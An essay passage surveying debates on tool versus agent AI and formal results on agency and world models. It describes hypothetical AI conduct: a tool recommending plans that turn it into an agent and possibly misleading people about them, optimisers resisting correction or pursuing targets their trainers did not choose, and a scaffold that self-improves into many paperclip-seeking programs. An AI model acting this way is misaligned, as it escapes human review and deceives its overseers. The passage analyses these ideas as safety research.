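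Another commenter proposed avoiding this by replacing the real user in the planner's model with an imaginary one who always follows the recommendation. The wording would then not affect a plan's score, so the search would not select for persuasion. This is the first of the two readings above, in which the program predicts what happens if people carry out A. It addresses manipulation, but a plan could still have a harmful side effect that the summary omits.

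Karnofsky answered that ordinary software developers had repeatedly made programs intelligible to people who do not think the way the programs work, again citing Google Maps. Yudkowsky thought the comparison weak, because Google Maps is far simpler than a human brain. The winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict film ratings, blended 107 algorithms, and the reasons for its predictions would be much harder to follow. He also denied that software normally works by giving advice. A computer reallocates memory, a car adjusts its fuel mixture and a trading program places orders, all without a person's approval.

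Researchers could test much of this disagreement by giving people plans with hidden flaws and measuring what proportion of the flaws they catch as the plans become harder. If people kept catching most of them, Karnofsky's second step would provide real protection. If they caught almost none in the hardest plans, a system that only advises would have nearly as much influence over events as one that acts, as long as people kept taking its advice.

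### The best plan may be an agent

Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* describes a plan that such a search might find. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best way to achieve a goal with the resources they control. The tool is itself one of those resources, and it is clever and may be the most effective of them. Armstrong argues that for almost any goal, the best plan would therefore be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, and that the cleverer the tool, the better this plan becomes. The plan might not be explicit about this. It might involve copying the software into another design, or simply getting people to consult the tool often and always follow its suggestions.

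A commenter objected that a tool does nothing by default, and that a tool told to do a finite task "and stop" will not create a second system that carries on, because that would break the instruction. Armstrong answered that a program can suggest a plan for something that continues and then stop, so stopping the calculation does not limit the effects of its output. The commenter replied that Google Maps, when asked for the way to Tunbridge Wells, does not give the way to Timbuktu.

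A route planner's options are sequences of roads, so it can't consider "install this program in a robot", however fast it becomes. Armstrong's plan can only come from a system whose options include changes to computer systems and whose world model includes the system itself. The argument therefore depends heavily on Ngo's trait of self-awareness, the understanding that one is part of the world, and search alone would not be enough.

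Armstrong also writes that the tool is "motivated" to have people turn it into an agent, and his title says that tools "want" this. His premises don't support those words, because they show that a certain plan would score highly, which gives the program no stake in whether anyone follows it. He does say that a tool might mislead people about its plan, depending on how they have programmed its preferences, but a person still has to accept the proposal. His argument does support the conclusion that people who keep choosing the highest-scoring plan may end up with an agent even though they asked for a tool. Armstrong accepted that the argument holds clearly in a toy case and that the real question was how far it generalises.

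### Gwern's two arguments for agents

People might build agents even if no tool suggests it. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues that agents will beat tools commercially and will also be more intelligent.

The commercial argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule about the limits of speeding up one part of a process. If a human check takes a fraction *h* of the total time, the process can run at most 1/*h* times as fast, even if everything else becomes instantaneous. A trading system in which the human accounts for half the delay can therefore at most double its speed. As the machine gets faster, the human check takes up a larger share of the remaining time, so removing it produces a larger speedup.

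People may also stop contributing much to the results. In "advanced chess", where people play with help from programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later they mainly picked among moves that programs suggested. From about 2007, by Gwern's account, victories came increasingly from human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. The human contribution shrank to preparing openings. Chess suits this argument well because each game has a clear result and the goal never changes. Where people disagree about the goal, or a rare error would be very harmful, human checks may remain worth the delay. Gwern grants that regulation and the fear of disasters could slow adoption, but expects the pressure to continue. His reading list includes a contrary forecast, Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which argues that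 specialised tools will win economically.

In the second, less familiar argument, Gwern holds that choosing what to compute and what to observe is itself a kind of action, and that systems which make these choices learn better. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the temperature, somewhere between 0 and 100 degrees, at which a material melts. If it tests temperatures at random, it needs on the order of a hundred tests to get within one degree. If it chooses each test based on the last result, starting at 50 and halving the range every time, it needs seven. In general, the number of tests needed for an error of ε falls from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε). Gwern cites theoretical results of this form for toy problems.

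His other examples cover every stage of building and running a network. Some networks concentrate their computation on the most relevant part of an input, and others compute for longer on difficult cases. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves in human games. It then improved from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself, partly because it could explore positions that the human games did not contain.

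Gwern adds a short proof that the best policy available to an agent is at least as good as the best available to a tool. An agent can choose to do nothing except communicate, which makes it a tool, so every policy available to a tool is also available to an agent. The proof is correct, but it concerns only the best policy that exists. To find that policy, as Gwern notes, the agent needs enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful, and it has to look far enough ahead for exploration to be worthwhile.

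The larger problem with the learning argument is that it counts too much as action. A network that gives more weight to one corner of a photograph has selected something, but it hasn't pursued a goal in the world, and a tool in Karnofsky's sense could do the same. The halving rule could also run as a tool that proposes each temperature and leaves a technician to perform the test. The laboratory would still need only seven tests but would have to wait for the technician each time, which is the disadvantage Amdahl's law already describes. AlphaGo needed to act in simulated games during training, but afterwards its owners could use it purely to recommend moves. Gwern makes a strong case that selection improves learning, but he does not show that the finished system must be free to act in the world.

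### A predictor that answers with a program

The systems that later became most capable began as text predictors, which were closer to Karnofsky's picture than to the goal-driven machines he was arguing against. Veedrac (2022), in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, uses a story to ask whether such a predictor would be safe. The imagined model has no wants, keeps no memory between calls, and can do about ten seconds' worth of human thought per call. Its owner, who has read the arguments about AI risk, has checked all this and feels reassured.

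The owner asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests two online shops. Asked for a better way, it replies with a short program, a plain scaffold that calls a language model to list ideas for getting paperclips, calls it again to write code for each idea, and runs whatever comes back. The reply offers only what a knowledgeable adviser might, which is that a language model in a loop is a good way to get things done. It isn't an attempt to extend the model's own life or power, and even the name of the command that would call the model is made up.

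In what Veedrac calls the true ending, the owner reads the program and doesn't run it. In the other version, the owner runs it, and it might crash, place a large number of unwanted orders, or be good enough to improve itself. In that last case, one call to the model produces code to coordinate the many copies better. Later calls add error handling and a shared database, until a "civilization" of programs is working on paperclips, even though the model at the centre is no cleverer than before.

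Veedrac concludes that the danger lies in "optimality", the capacity to find very good answers, and that an agent is just one of the most effective answers to find. This resembles Armstrong's argument, but it doesn't require a misleading tool or a motive. Its conceptual part is hard to dispute, because a program is text, so a system that only produces text can produce an agent. The disaster that follows also requires each call to write code that works in surroundings the model knows little about, and errors to stay rare enough for thousands of calls to build on one another. These are predictions about competence, and a story can show that they are coherent but not that they are likely to come true.

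The owner's refusal also matters more than the story's conclusion suggests. Reading the code before running it is the human step that Karnofsky wanted to preserve, and it works here because the program is only a few lines long. Yudkowsky's worry would apply again if the program were a hundred thousand lines long.

In a response to Gwern, the computer scientist Boaz Barak took a more favourable view of the same kind of system. He thought that training a very large network to predict a fixed body of text was hard to beat as a way of turning computation into intelligence. He described the pretrained part of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, as an "intelligence forklift" that had taken 99.9 per cent of the computation, and the further training that made it a useful chatbot as a light adapter. Under this specialisation, agents would be thin additions to large static predictors, which would supply most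 of the intelligence. Barak did not deny that agents are useful or that people will build them, and he did not insist on a human in every loop.

Barak's percentage measures where the computation went, but a part that used little of it can still change a great deal. Connecting a route planner to a car's steering takes little work compared with mapping a country, yet it lets the planner drive the car. Veedrac likewise observes that the agent need not be the clever part of the system and could be a few badly written scripts. The percentage also applies to only one generation of models. If developers spent a large share of their computation on reinforcement learning over long tasks, the adapter would no longer be a small part of training, and Gwern's expectation that systems learn best by acting would look more plausible. Whether that happens is a question about developers' training budgets that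 philosophical analysis can't settle.

### Does finishing long tasks require wanting?

By 2023 some observers were asking when those who had predicted goal-driven AI would admit that language models had turned out to want very little. AI systems at the time were poor at tasks such as large, novel engineering projects, and they showed little that looked like desire. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2023) replied that these were more or less the same fact.

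The argument depends on what Soares means by wanting. A system wants an outcome "in the behaviourist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. He makes no claim about feelings or internal states. Nobody says that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. A chess program that wins however its opponent plays is a limited case of this kind of wanting.

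Soares then argues that long tasks in the real world produce surprises that no one can list beforehand. A system that drifts towards a new aim at each surprise will not finish, so one that finishes reliably must keep returning to the same target. Returning to the same target despite obstacles is what he means by wanting. He calls the point almost tautological, and it is mostly conceptual, because under his definition wanting is close to the same thing as succeeding across varied obstacles. He also claims, with less argument, that the target need not be the one the trainers chose. For example, evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans invented birth control. This second claim is a prediction about what training produces, and most of the risk depends on it.

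Paul Christiano, an AI-safety researcher, objected that a system may be good at answering "Which action would lead to the most X?" without wanting X. The test is to ask it the same question about Y. If it answers equally well, it has a general skill at working out which actions lead to which outcomes, and the user chooses the goal. He wrote that language models in a loop already adapted to obstacles in this way, but that this did not show that they had preferences about their own training or would resist correction, which arguments about AI risk depend on. He thought Soares's definition made the conclusion easy to reach and then let readers take it for a stronger claim.

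Another participant defended Soares with an earlier comment of his about the size of plans. A full plan for a research project would have to specify what to do after every possible result. With three possible results for each of 20 experiments, the plan would have about 3.5 billion branches. An adviser therefore can't write it all out in advance and has to look at each result as it arrives. On this view, the adviser is then steering the project, and calling it an "oracle" only makes that sound more comforting.

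Christiano's side replied that people can ask for the next step each time something happens, and that asking many times need not differ from asking once. One participant described how such a system might be trained for a six-month project. Human raters would look at an hour of its work at a time and score how promising its actions seemed. The system would learn to take steps that look good to a rater rather than to secure the final result by any means. It might perform worse for that reason, though nobody in the exchange knew how much worse. The same participant compared it to a company whose departments pursue long projects although no single part aims at the whole. A critic answered that companies work because employees want to satisfy their managers, so the company still relies on what its staff want.

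The two sides agreed on more than their tone suggested. A participant who sympathised with Soares accepted that a system would be very safe if it wanted whatever its prompt told it to want and people could read its reasoning. He preferred to say that such a system wants things in a transparent and controllable way, while Christiano would rather say that it does not want them in the relevant sense. This difference is a matter of wording. The remaining question, whether aims stay under the control of the prompt as systems learn to do longer tasks, can be tested. Measurements of how long a task a system can complete are only indirect evidence about Soares's first claim, because they record success without testing whether a new instruction would redirect the system.

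### Turner's prediction

Alex Turner, another AI-safety researcher, asked for predictions that would distinguish Soares's theory from its rivals, and offered some of his own. He expected most real-world agency to come from scaffolds that directly prompt a language model for it, in a cycle of planning, criticising, executing and summarising, rather than from the model itself. He also expected AI systems to manage long tasks, such as writing a book with foreshadowing, without any general tendency to pursue goals from one situation to the next.

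For this example, he gave a 70 per cent chance that, by 1 December 2025, AI systems could write novels that won at least half of their comparisons with a randomly chosen novel from a typical American bookshop. The judges would be either people who did not know which novel was which or language models that agreed with human judges at least 70 per cent of the time on similar tasks. If that happened, he was 85 per cent confident that systems "basically as tool-like as GPT-4" could do it. His estimates imply a probability of about 60 per cent (0.7 × 0.85) that a tool-like system would pass this test.

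The date has passed, apparently without anyone running the comparison. The nearest evidence comes from much shorter work. *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors* reports a test with eight very short stories, in which readers on average identified the origin of three, where guessing would give four. Three of the four stories they rated highest were by AI. *AIs can beat human fiction writers* attributes such results mainly to the weakness of the professionals' stories, and notes that very short fiction takes different skills from novels. A critic who had begun reading the entries to *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest* found them "not slop" but not especially good, and added that much human fiction is no better. None of this counts for or against Turner, because novels were chosen for the need to keep a plot together over hundreds of pages.

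A novel may not have been the best choice. Christiano remarked that a writer can decide what will happen, note it down and then insert the hints. Writing a novel doesn't involve the setbacks that come with working in a laboratory or a market, so a system could succeed at it without the kind of persistence that Soares had in mind.

The second half of the prediction is harder to judge. One commenter replied that the disagreement was almost entirely about what counts as "tool-like", and that researchers needed many more scientific insights before they could measure it. Turner suggested that people could settle a bet without a formal definition, for instance by polling researchers on how much a system behaved as if it wanted things, and leave the bet unresolved if the answers were unclear. But a poll would record opinions, which depend on what the respondents think the system includes.

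### Where the system ends

Another commenter made this point with a calculator. A calculator turns inputs into outputs, and nothing outside the calculation affects the result. It does not change when it is put inside a larger machine that pursues some state of the world. The calculator is still a tool but the whole machine is not, so the classification depends on where one draws the boundary.

Suppose the larger machine keeps a water tank at 500 litres. A sensor reads 440, so a controller uses the calculator to subtract 440 from 500, which gives 60. The pump delivers 10 litres a minute, so the controller uses the calculator again to divide 60 by 10, and runs the pump for six minutes. If someone then drains 100 litres, the same two calculations lead the controller to run the pump for ten minutes. The machine returns to 500 litres despite the interference, which makes it a very modest case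 of wanting in Soares's sense. The calculator has no such tendency, since it would work out the figures for emptying the tank just as well, and the target of 500 is only a number entered into it.

A language model in a scaffold can have the same structure. The model acts as the calculator, answering "what should happen next?", while the scaffold takes the place of the controller, the sensor and the pump. Christiano's description fits the model and Soares's fits the model and scaffold together, so both can be right about the same machine. The boundary of the system can also be drawn to include people. Google Maps displays a route, and adding a driver who always obeys it makes a system that gets a car across town. Gwern notes that with thousands of such drivers, Google Maps changes the traffic it is predicting.

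Although we choose where to draw the boundary, some questions about agency are not arbitrary. Engineers know that the calculator has no preference for a full tank because they know everything it computes, but they don't know everything a language model computes. The commenter who introduced the calculator proposed two conditions for a tool-like component. Nobody could usefully describe it as having unconditional preferences about the outside world, and a random sample of its behaviour would almost never be a powerful optimiser that resists correction. The commenter thought that most models trained only to predict varied text came close to meeting both conditions, that systems trained by reinforcement learning on rare and distant rewards did not, and that models adjusted with human feedback fell in between.

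So whether a model is like the calculator depends partly on its training, and an observer cannot tell from the performance of the whole system. Researchers can test this by changing one part and holding the rest fixed. For example, they can give the scaffold a different goal. If the system pursues it equally well, the aim came from the text they supplied, but if it keeps steering towards something the text does not mention, the aim came from inside the model. They can also remove the planning steps from the scaffold to see how much of the system's persistence depended on them.

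## Formal results: is counterfactual reasoning required?

Giving a system a new goal and watching what it does is a "what if" experiment. Some researchers have based mathematical definitions of agency on such experiments, and others have proved theorems about what a system must have learned if it does well in them. These results bear on whether an agent must reason counterfactually, but people use "counterfactual" for three different things. Suppose a mouse has to go left or right in search of cheese.

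- *Adaptation.* A researcher asks what the mouse would do if its moves had different effects, for example because the cheese was somewhere else. The researcher does the counterfactual thinking, and the mouse only has to behave differently.
- *Counterfactual search.* The mouse itself predicts what it would find on each side and compares the two before it moves.
- *Hindsight.* The mouse has gone right and found nothing, and it works out whether it would have found the cheese by going left.

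Only counterfactual search and hindsight involve reasoning by the mouse itself. A definition of agency that requires adaptation therefore doesn't require counterfactual reasoning, though its wording may suggest that it does.

### Systems that would act differently

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock of the right size can block a pipe very well, but it isn't an agent by this definition because it would not grow if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

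Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way with probability 0.25. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square otherwise. The mouse's chances of getting it are:

- going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- going left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

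The mouse goes right. If researchers move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, the two figures swap, and a mouse that knows about the change goes left. The same happens if they instead make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose.

Kenton and colleagues turn this into an experimental procedure for finding agents in a system without identifying them in advance. The mouse must be able to learn about each experimental change, for example over many repeated trials.

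1. *Find out what affects what.* Researchers hold everything fixed except two quantities, vary one and see whether the other changes. Here the mouse's policy changes with both the slipperiness of the ice and the placing of the cheese.
2. *Find out what the mouse wants for its own sake.* They arrange things so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. The mouse then stops responding to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means to the cheese.
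3. *Check that the mouse responds because of what its choice brings about.* They fix the mouse's position whatever it chooses. A mouse that was choosing for the sake of the cheese now has no reason to respond to where the cheese is.
4. *Label the variables.* The mouse's choice is a decision, and getting the cheese is its goal.

By the check in step 3, the route planner's display is clearly not a decision. Although the program appears to adapt by displaying a different route when the traffic changes, it would display that route even if every driver ignored the screen. A program that chose its display for its effect on journeys would have no reason to change it in that case. This result fits Karnofsky's view that such a program is a tool.

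Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure labels every variable correctly under five assumptions. One is that each agent makes the best possible choice for its goals after every change. Another is that researchers can set every rule in the system as they like, which they might manage in a computer simulation but rarely anywhere else. Under weaker conditions, the procedure still finds decisions, but it may also report some that are not there.

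The definition does not require counterfactual search. A mouse can adapt when the cheese is moved, without predicting anything, if it becomes a little more likely to repeat any move that ends in cheese and occasionally tries the other side. After the researchers move the cheese, going left succeeds more often, so the mouse gradually comes to favour the left.

### Whether the system's origin counts

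Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, a thermostat alone is not an agent, though Dennett kept it as a degenerate case. If someone altered the heater so that switching it on cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold, and the room would get colder. The thermostat's designers would have wired it differently had they known the heater would behave this way, so the thermostat *together with the process that created it* does adapt, and that larger system is an agent.

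Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning in the same way. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, so the training process is an agent. The finished policy generally isn't, because it stops changing when training ends. They accept that having to consider a system's origin is inconvenient, but they think simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. This is plausible for the thermostat, whose designers did all the thinking about how to keep a room warm.

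A language model in a scaffold is harder to classify. Its developers have usually stopped training it, but if a command that used to delete files starts copying them instead, the model may stop using the command once evidence of the change appears in the text that the scaffold has accumulated. If that text counts as part of the system, the system has adapted its policy. If the text is only an input, the same fixed policy has responded to a new input.

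Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, do not consider the system's origin. They start with a machine whose workings are already known. Its internal state changes with each input, and its output depends on that state. They ask whether the internal states can be consistently interpreted as beliefs about a hidden world. The beliefs must change with each input exactly according to Bayes' theorem (the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence), and the outputs must be the best actions for some goal, given those beliefs. A problem in which a decision-maker has to act without seeing the full state of the world is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. For Biehl and Virgo, an agent is a machine paired with such an interpretation.

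Even a counter can meet these conditions. Suppose a machine detects a smell of cheese from the left or the right at each step, adding 1 for the right and subtracting 1 for the left. The interpreter assumes that the cheese stays on one side, that both sides were equally likely at the start, and that the smell comes from the correct side 75 per cent of the time. Each smell from the right then multiplies the odds that the cheese is there by 0.75/0.25 = 3, so a count of 2 stands for odds of 9 to 1, or a belief of 0.9 that the cheese is on the right. If the machine goes right when the count is positive and left when it is negative, it always takes the best action for those beliefs, although it only adds, subtracts and checks a sign.

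The interpretation has to be consistent but needn't be correct, so the counter would qualify even if there were no cheese in the building. A policy that no longer changes can therefore be an agent under Biehl and Virgo's definition but not under that of Kenton and colleagues. Biehl and Virgo themselves say the two approaches differ in how they treat a system's origin. Their definition is stricter in one respect, because it excludes any machine that updates its beliefs only approximately, as animals presumably do. They offer it as one precise example of a definition and do not claim that all agents are rational.

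The definition also seems to cover trivial cases. A machine with one internal state and one output qualifies if the interpreter imagines a world in which that output is always the best one. Dennett's lectern is a similar case, because it can be interpreted as wanting to stay exactly where it is.

### Robust decisions and causal models

These definitions leave open what a competent system has to know. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that a system that keeps making good decisions after many kinds of change to its environment must have learned a *causal model*. Such a model records which things affect which, so it can predict what will happen if someone intervenes.

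Suppose a system judges from wet pavement whether it has rained. In past records, rain and wet pavement go together, but the same records would fit a world in which wet pavement caused rain. The two possibilities differ when someone hoses the pavement. If the system is told about the hose and stops relying on the pavement, it has shown that it treats rain as the cause.

The system's decisions can also reveal probabilities. Suppose the system cannot see outside and recommends an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not. Researchers tell it that they will make it rain with probability *m* and otherwise leave the weather alone. If the natural chance of rain is *r*, the total chance is *m* + (1 − *m*)*r*. They raise *m* slowly from zero, and the system first recommends the umbrella at *m* = 2/7. The total chance must be one half at that point, so the researchers can work out, without looking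 inside the system, that it puts *r* at 0.3. The proof works similarly, by mixing interventions and finding the mixtures at which the best decision changes.

Richens and Everitt show that, except in some finely balanced cases, optimal decisions under all such mixtures reveal the causal structure and the probabilities of everything that affects the outcome. Nearly optimal decisions reveal an approximate model, which may lack weak causal links. When the system falls only slightly short of optimal, the model's errors grow in proportion to the shortfall. Conversely, anyone with an approximately correct causal model can work out nearly optimal decisions from it.

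This strongly supports the idea that flexible judgement requires causal knowledge, but the theorem applies only when the system's decision doesn't influence the environment that determines the outcome. Recommending an umbrella meets this condition, because it doesn't change the weather. Steering a car or editing a program does not, because each action changes the situation for the next one. The theorem therefore covers prediction and classification better than the extended activity that most people associate with agents.

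### What many-step goals reveal

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider actions that do change the environment. Responding partly to Brooks's case against internal models, they argue that it cannot hold for a system that can pursue a wide enough range of goals.

Their environment consists of a set of *states* and a set of at least two *actions*. For each state and action there are fixed probabilities of moving to each possible next state, and these *transition probabilities* are what a world model has to approximate. The theorem assumes that:

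- there are finitely many states, and the probabilities never change;
- the system can get from any state to any other eventually;
- the system sees the full state at every step;
- its policy always gives the same action for the same history and goal.

A simple goal is to bring about some state or action now, at the next step, or eventually. Longer goals put simple goals in order, and the number of simple goals in the sequence is the goal's *depth*, *n*. Goals can also include alternatives. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot has to either carry out a repair or find an engineer and report the fault.

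The system can fall short of the best possible policy, and its *failure rate*, *δ*, measures by how much. If *δ* = 0.1, its chance of achieving any goal up to depth *n* must be at least 90 per cent of the best achievable chance. If the best possible policy would achieve a goal half the time, the system must achieve it at least 45 per cent of the time.

Theorem 1 states that the policy of any such system determines an estimate of every transition probability. If the true probability is *p*, the error satisfies:

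error ≤ √[ 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ]

For *p* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.1, this gives:

- at depth 51: √[0.5 / (50 × 0.9)] ≈ 0.105
- at depth 5,001: √[0.5 / (5,000 × 0.9)] ≈ 0.0105

Making the goals about a hundred times as deep reduces the possible error to a tenth. Depth can also make up for poor performance. A system with a failure rate of 0.9 must still encode this probability to within about 0.03 if its guarantee extends to depth 5,001. The error can matter more for rare events. If a transition happens 1 per cent of the time, its encoded probability may be out by about 0.02 at depth 51, so a system could meet the condition and still treat the transition as impossible, which would matter if it were a serious accident.

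### How the model comes out of the policy

The proof extracts the estimate by giving the system either-or goals. The icy floor can serve as an illustration if the mouse is able to walk back to the middle after each move. Researchers want to know how often a step to the right succeeds, and they offer the mouse two ways to achieve its goal:

- make its first move to the right, then try the step from the middle four times and succeed *at most k* times;
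- make its first move to the left, then try the same step four times and succeed *more than k* times.

The mouse cannot influence the ice, so once it has made its first move its chance of achieving the goal is fixed. All it can do is begin with the alternative that is more likely to come true. Researchers run through the values of *k* and record only the first move. If the true chance of success is 0.75, the best choices are:

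| Limit *k* | Chance of at most *k* successes | Chance of more than *k* | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.004 | 0.996 | Left |
| 1 | 0.051 | 0.949 | Left |
| 2 | 0.262 | 0.738 | Left |
| 3 | 0.684 | 0.316 | Right |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | Right |

The first move changes at *k* = 3, and 3 successes out of 4 attempts gives an estimate of 0.75. The estimate is exact partly by luck, because any chance between about 0.61 and 0.84 would produce the same column of moves. More attempts narrow this range, so deeper goals allow better estimates. Each attempt takes two steps, one to reach the middle and try the move and one for the result, and the opening move adds one more. Four attempts make a goal of depth 9, and depth 51 allows 25 attempts. A mouse with some failure rate may also change its first move slightly too early or too late, which makes the estimate less accurate.

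Richens and colleagues explain that the "good regulator theorem" of 1970 shows only that anything that controls a system well responds in a fixed way. The theorem was supposed to show that such a controller must be a model of the system, but a controller that did the same thing in every situation would satisfy it. The theorem that Richens and colleagues prove establishes much more, because the recovered probabilities have to match the real environment, whereas the beliefs that Biehl and Virgo ascribe to a machine can be entirely wrong.

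The assumptions are still demanding. A coding agent that deletes the only copy of a file may be unable to return to the earlier state, and it rarely sees everything relevant on the computer. The failure rate also has to hold for every goal up to the given depth, so a single goal the agent can't handle removes the guarantee. The proof uses only a small set of either-or goals, but these are strange tasks, and a system could be excellent at writing software but unable to handle them.

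Richens and colleagues tested agents that break the theorem's rule about failure. They generated random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, and trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities, and at the greatest depth its average error fell from 0.155 for the least trained agents to 0.031 for the most trained. However, all these agents used an explicit world model to choose their actions. The experiment therefore shows that researchers can recover a model from the behaviour of a system that has one, but it doesn't test systems trained without one.

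### Immediate goals, randomness and hidden states

Theorem 2 covers systems that pursue only immediate outcomes, which they achieve or miss in the step right after their first action. According to the theorem, nothing about the size of any transition probability can be inferred from such a system's policy, even if the policy is perfect for all goals of this kind. To reach the right-hand square at the next step, the mouse only has to know that going right is at least as good as going left, not whether it works 60 or 99 per cent of the time. In the extreme case, all actions have the same effects, so every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

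A system needs a world model when it has to evaluate whole sequences of steps. A short-sighted system might still contain one for some other reason, but its competence is not evidence that it does.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the assumptions behind Theorem 1. One is that the policy always gives the same action in the same circumstances. His version allows systems that choose partly at random, as long as the failure rate is below one half. Above that limit, a system could choose between the two alternatives by tossing a coin, and the odds could not be inferred from its choices. For example, if the alternatives have a 0.9 and a 0.1 chance of success, a coin toss succeeds half the time, which is more than half of the best possible 0.9. Randomness also makes the estimate less precise. With *p*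 = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.1, the maximum error at depth 51 rises from about 0.105 to about 0.19, though at depth 5,001 it is only about 0.013.

Cifuentes also drops the assumption that the system sees the full state. His theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the system, which he admits is counterintuitive. The theorem still holds because the either-or goals hardly require the system to find its way around. The only reasoning it needs is the arithmetic behind its first move. After that, it can wander at random until it happens to be in the right state and take the right action. The goals have no time limit, so in an environment where every state remains reachable, this will eventually happen as often as the goal requires.

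So the theorem is less impressive as a result about acting without full information. Its goals depend on the true states, and a system could achieve one without being able to tell that it had. Cifuentes points out that if the goals depended on what the system observes, a system to which every state looked alike could be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities. He adds that the result might also fail if slow success counted for less than quick success.

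His other improvement is to use much simpler goals. Each offers a choice between only two fixed sequences, such as slipping once or making several clean moves in a row. If the mouse slips with probability 0.25, it should prefer four clean moves (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32) to one slip, but prefer one slip to five clean moves (0.75⁵ ≈ 0.24). Those two choices alone show that the chance of slipping is between about 0.245 and 0.276. A system's choices can therefore reveal its knowledge even if it can't handle an enormous variety of goals.

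None of this shows that an agent needs hindsight. Suppose the mouse chose right and slipped to the left. If it had chosen left, it might have slipped to the right, because the ice was slippery at that moment whichever way it went. Or each direction might have its own separate chance of a slip, in which case the mouse would probably have reached the left as intended. Both accounts give the same transition probabilities, so a model that contains only those probabilities doesn't determine which is correct. Richens and colleagues say that a recovered model can be used to simulate counterfactual histories only with additional assumptions about structure.

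### The lookup table

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. This is true in the sense that any training method that produces such an agent must also lead it to acquire the information in a world model, but it does not imply that engineers have to build a model in. The theorem applies to any policy that performs well enough, whatever its architecture, so a network trained without a model would have to learn the information during training to perform that well.

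It doesn't follow that such a system must plan, as the route planner whose search an engineer had replaced with a table shows. A system could consist only of an enormous table that gives the next action for every goal and history. If the entries are good enough, the system satisfies the theorem's conditions, and researchers can extract a world model from it. For the icy floor, part of the table would read "left, left, left, right, right". A researcher can work out from those five entries that a step to the right succeeds about three-quarters of the time. But the number 0.75 isn't written anywhere in the table, and the system never uses it, because it only looks up the entry for its goal and history and takes the action listed there.

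Richens and colleagues accept this limit. They write that the theorem proves a policy encodes a world model, not that the system uses the model for planning or anything else. A planner and a lookup table with the same policy contain the same information in this sense, although only the planner compares predicted outcomes when it acts. The theorem shows that capable systems have the information needed for counterfactual search, but not whether they carry out the search.

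One reply is that the table is physically impossible, which is true for the full range of goals. In an environment like the one in the experiments, each of five actions can lead to as many as five states, so a single step can go up to 25 ways. Ten steps from a single starting point can then produce up to about 95 trillion histories, and the table needs entries for each of them under every goal. The number of goals grows even faster with depth. A real system with such broad abilities would need the compact storage that Dennett expected of brains.

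But this reply relies on storage limits, which are not part of the theorem. The goals used in the proof need only a small table. That environment has 2,000 combinations of starting state, action and next state. At depth 51, each combination needs 26 entries for the first move, one for every value of *k* from 0 to 25, which makes 52,000. Another 400 entries can specify how to get from any state to any other. The table would fit easily on a phone, and a system using it would be optimal on every goal in the proof.

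Compactness doesn't establish search either. A short rule could replace the five entries for the icy floor, such as "go right if *k* is at least three-quarters of the number of attempts, and otherwise go left". This rule contains and uses the probability, but it never simulates a sequence of moves. A trained network might contain rules like this, a real planner, or a mixture of the two, and it would perform the same on the either-or goals in each case.

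The table also tests the definitions. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, the table alone is not an agent, because its entries stay the same if someone changes the ice. It becomes part of an agent if we include whoever filled it in and would have filled it in differently for different ice. Under Biehl and Virgo's definition, a table of optimal actions for a single goal can qualify by itself. If the system keeps a record of its history, an interpreter can match each record with the beliefs an ideal reasoner would hold at that point, and the entries are the best actions for those beliefs. Neither result depends on whether the system compares options when it acts.

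People who think an agent must carry out such comparisons can reasonably say that the table only preserves the results of someone else's reasoning. Its entries may have come from a planner that worked out every case in advance, or from an immense amount of trial and error. This is a good reason to look at how a system acquired its policy, as Kenton and colleagues do, but it doesn't show that the finished system reasons. A record of the system's choices couldn't show that either. To find out, researchers have to change what the system stores about one transition and see whether its choices change to match. They have used a similar method to look for planning inside trained networks.

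## Inside trained networks: planning that nobody built in

A trained neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called *activations*. If a network works out future moves before choosing its current one, its activations should contain information about those moves, and changing that information should change the choice.

Suppose a network finds a chess move that wins by giving up a knight. Researchers who look inside might find evidence of any of these:

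- *Stored knowledge of good moves.* The network scores the knight move highly because similar moves won in its training data. It holds no information about what comes afterwards.
- *Look-ahead along one line.* The network also represents the follow-up, a checkmate with the rook, and chooses the knight move partly because of it.
- *Comparison of alternatives.* The network works out where the knight move leads and where some other move leads, and the choice depends on both results.

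Only comparison amounts to counterfactual search.

### Reading activations and changing them

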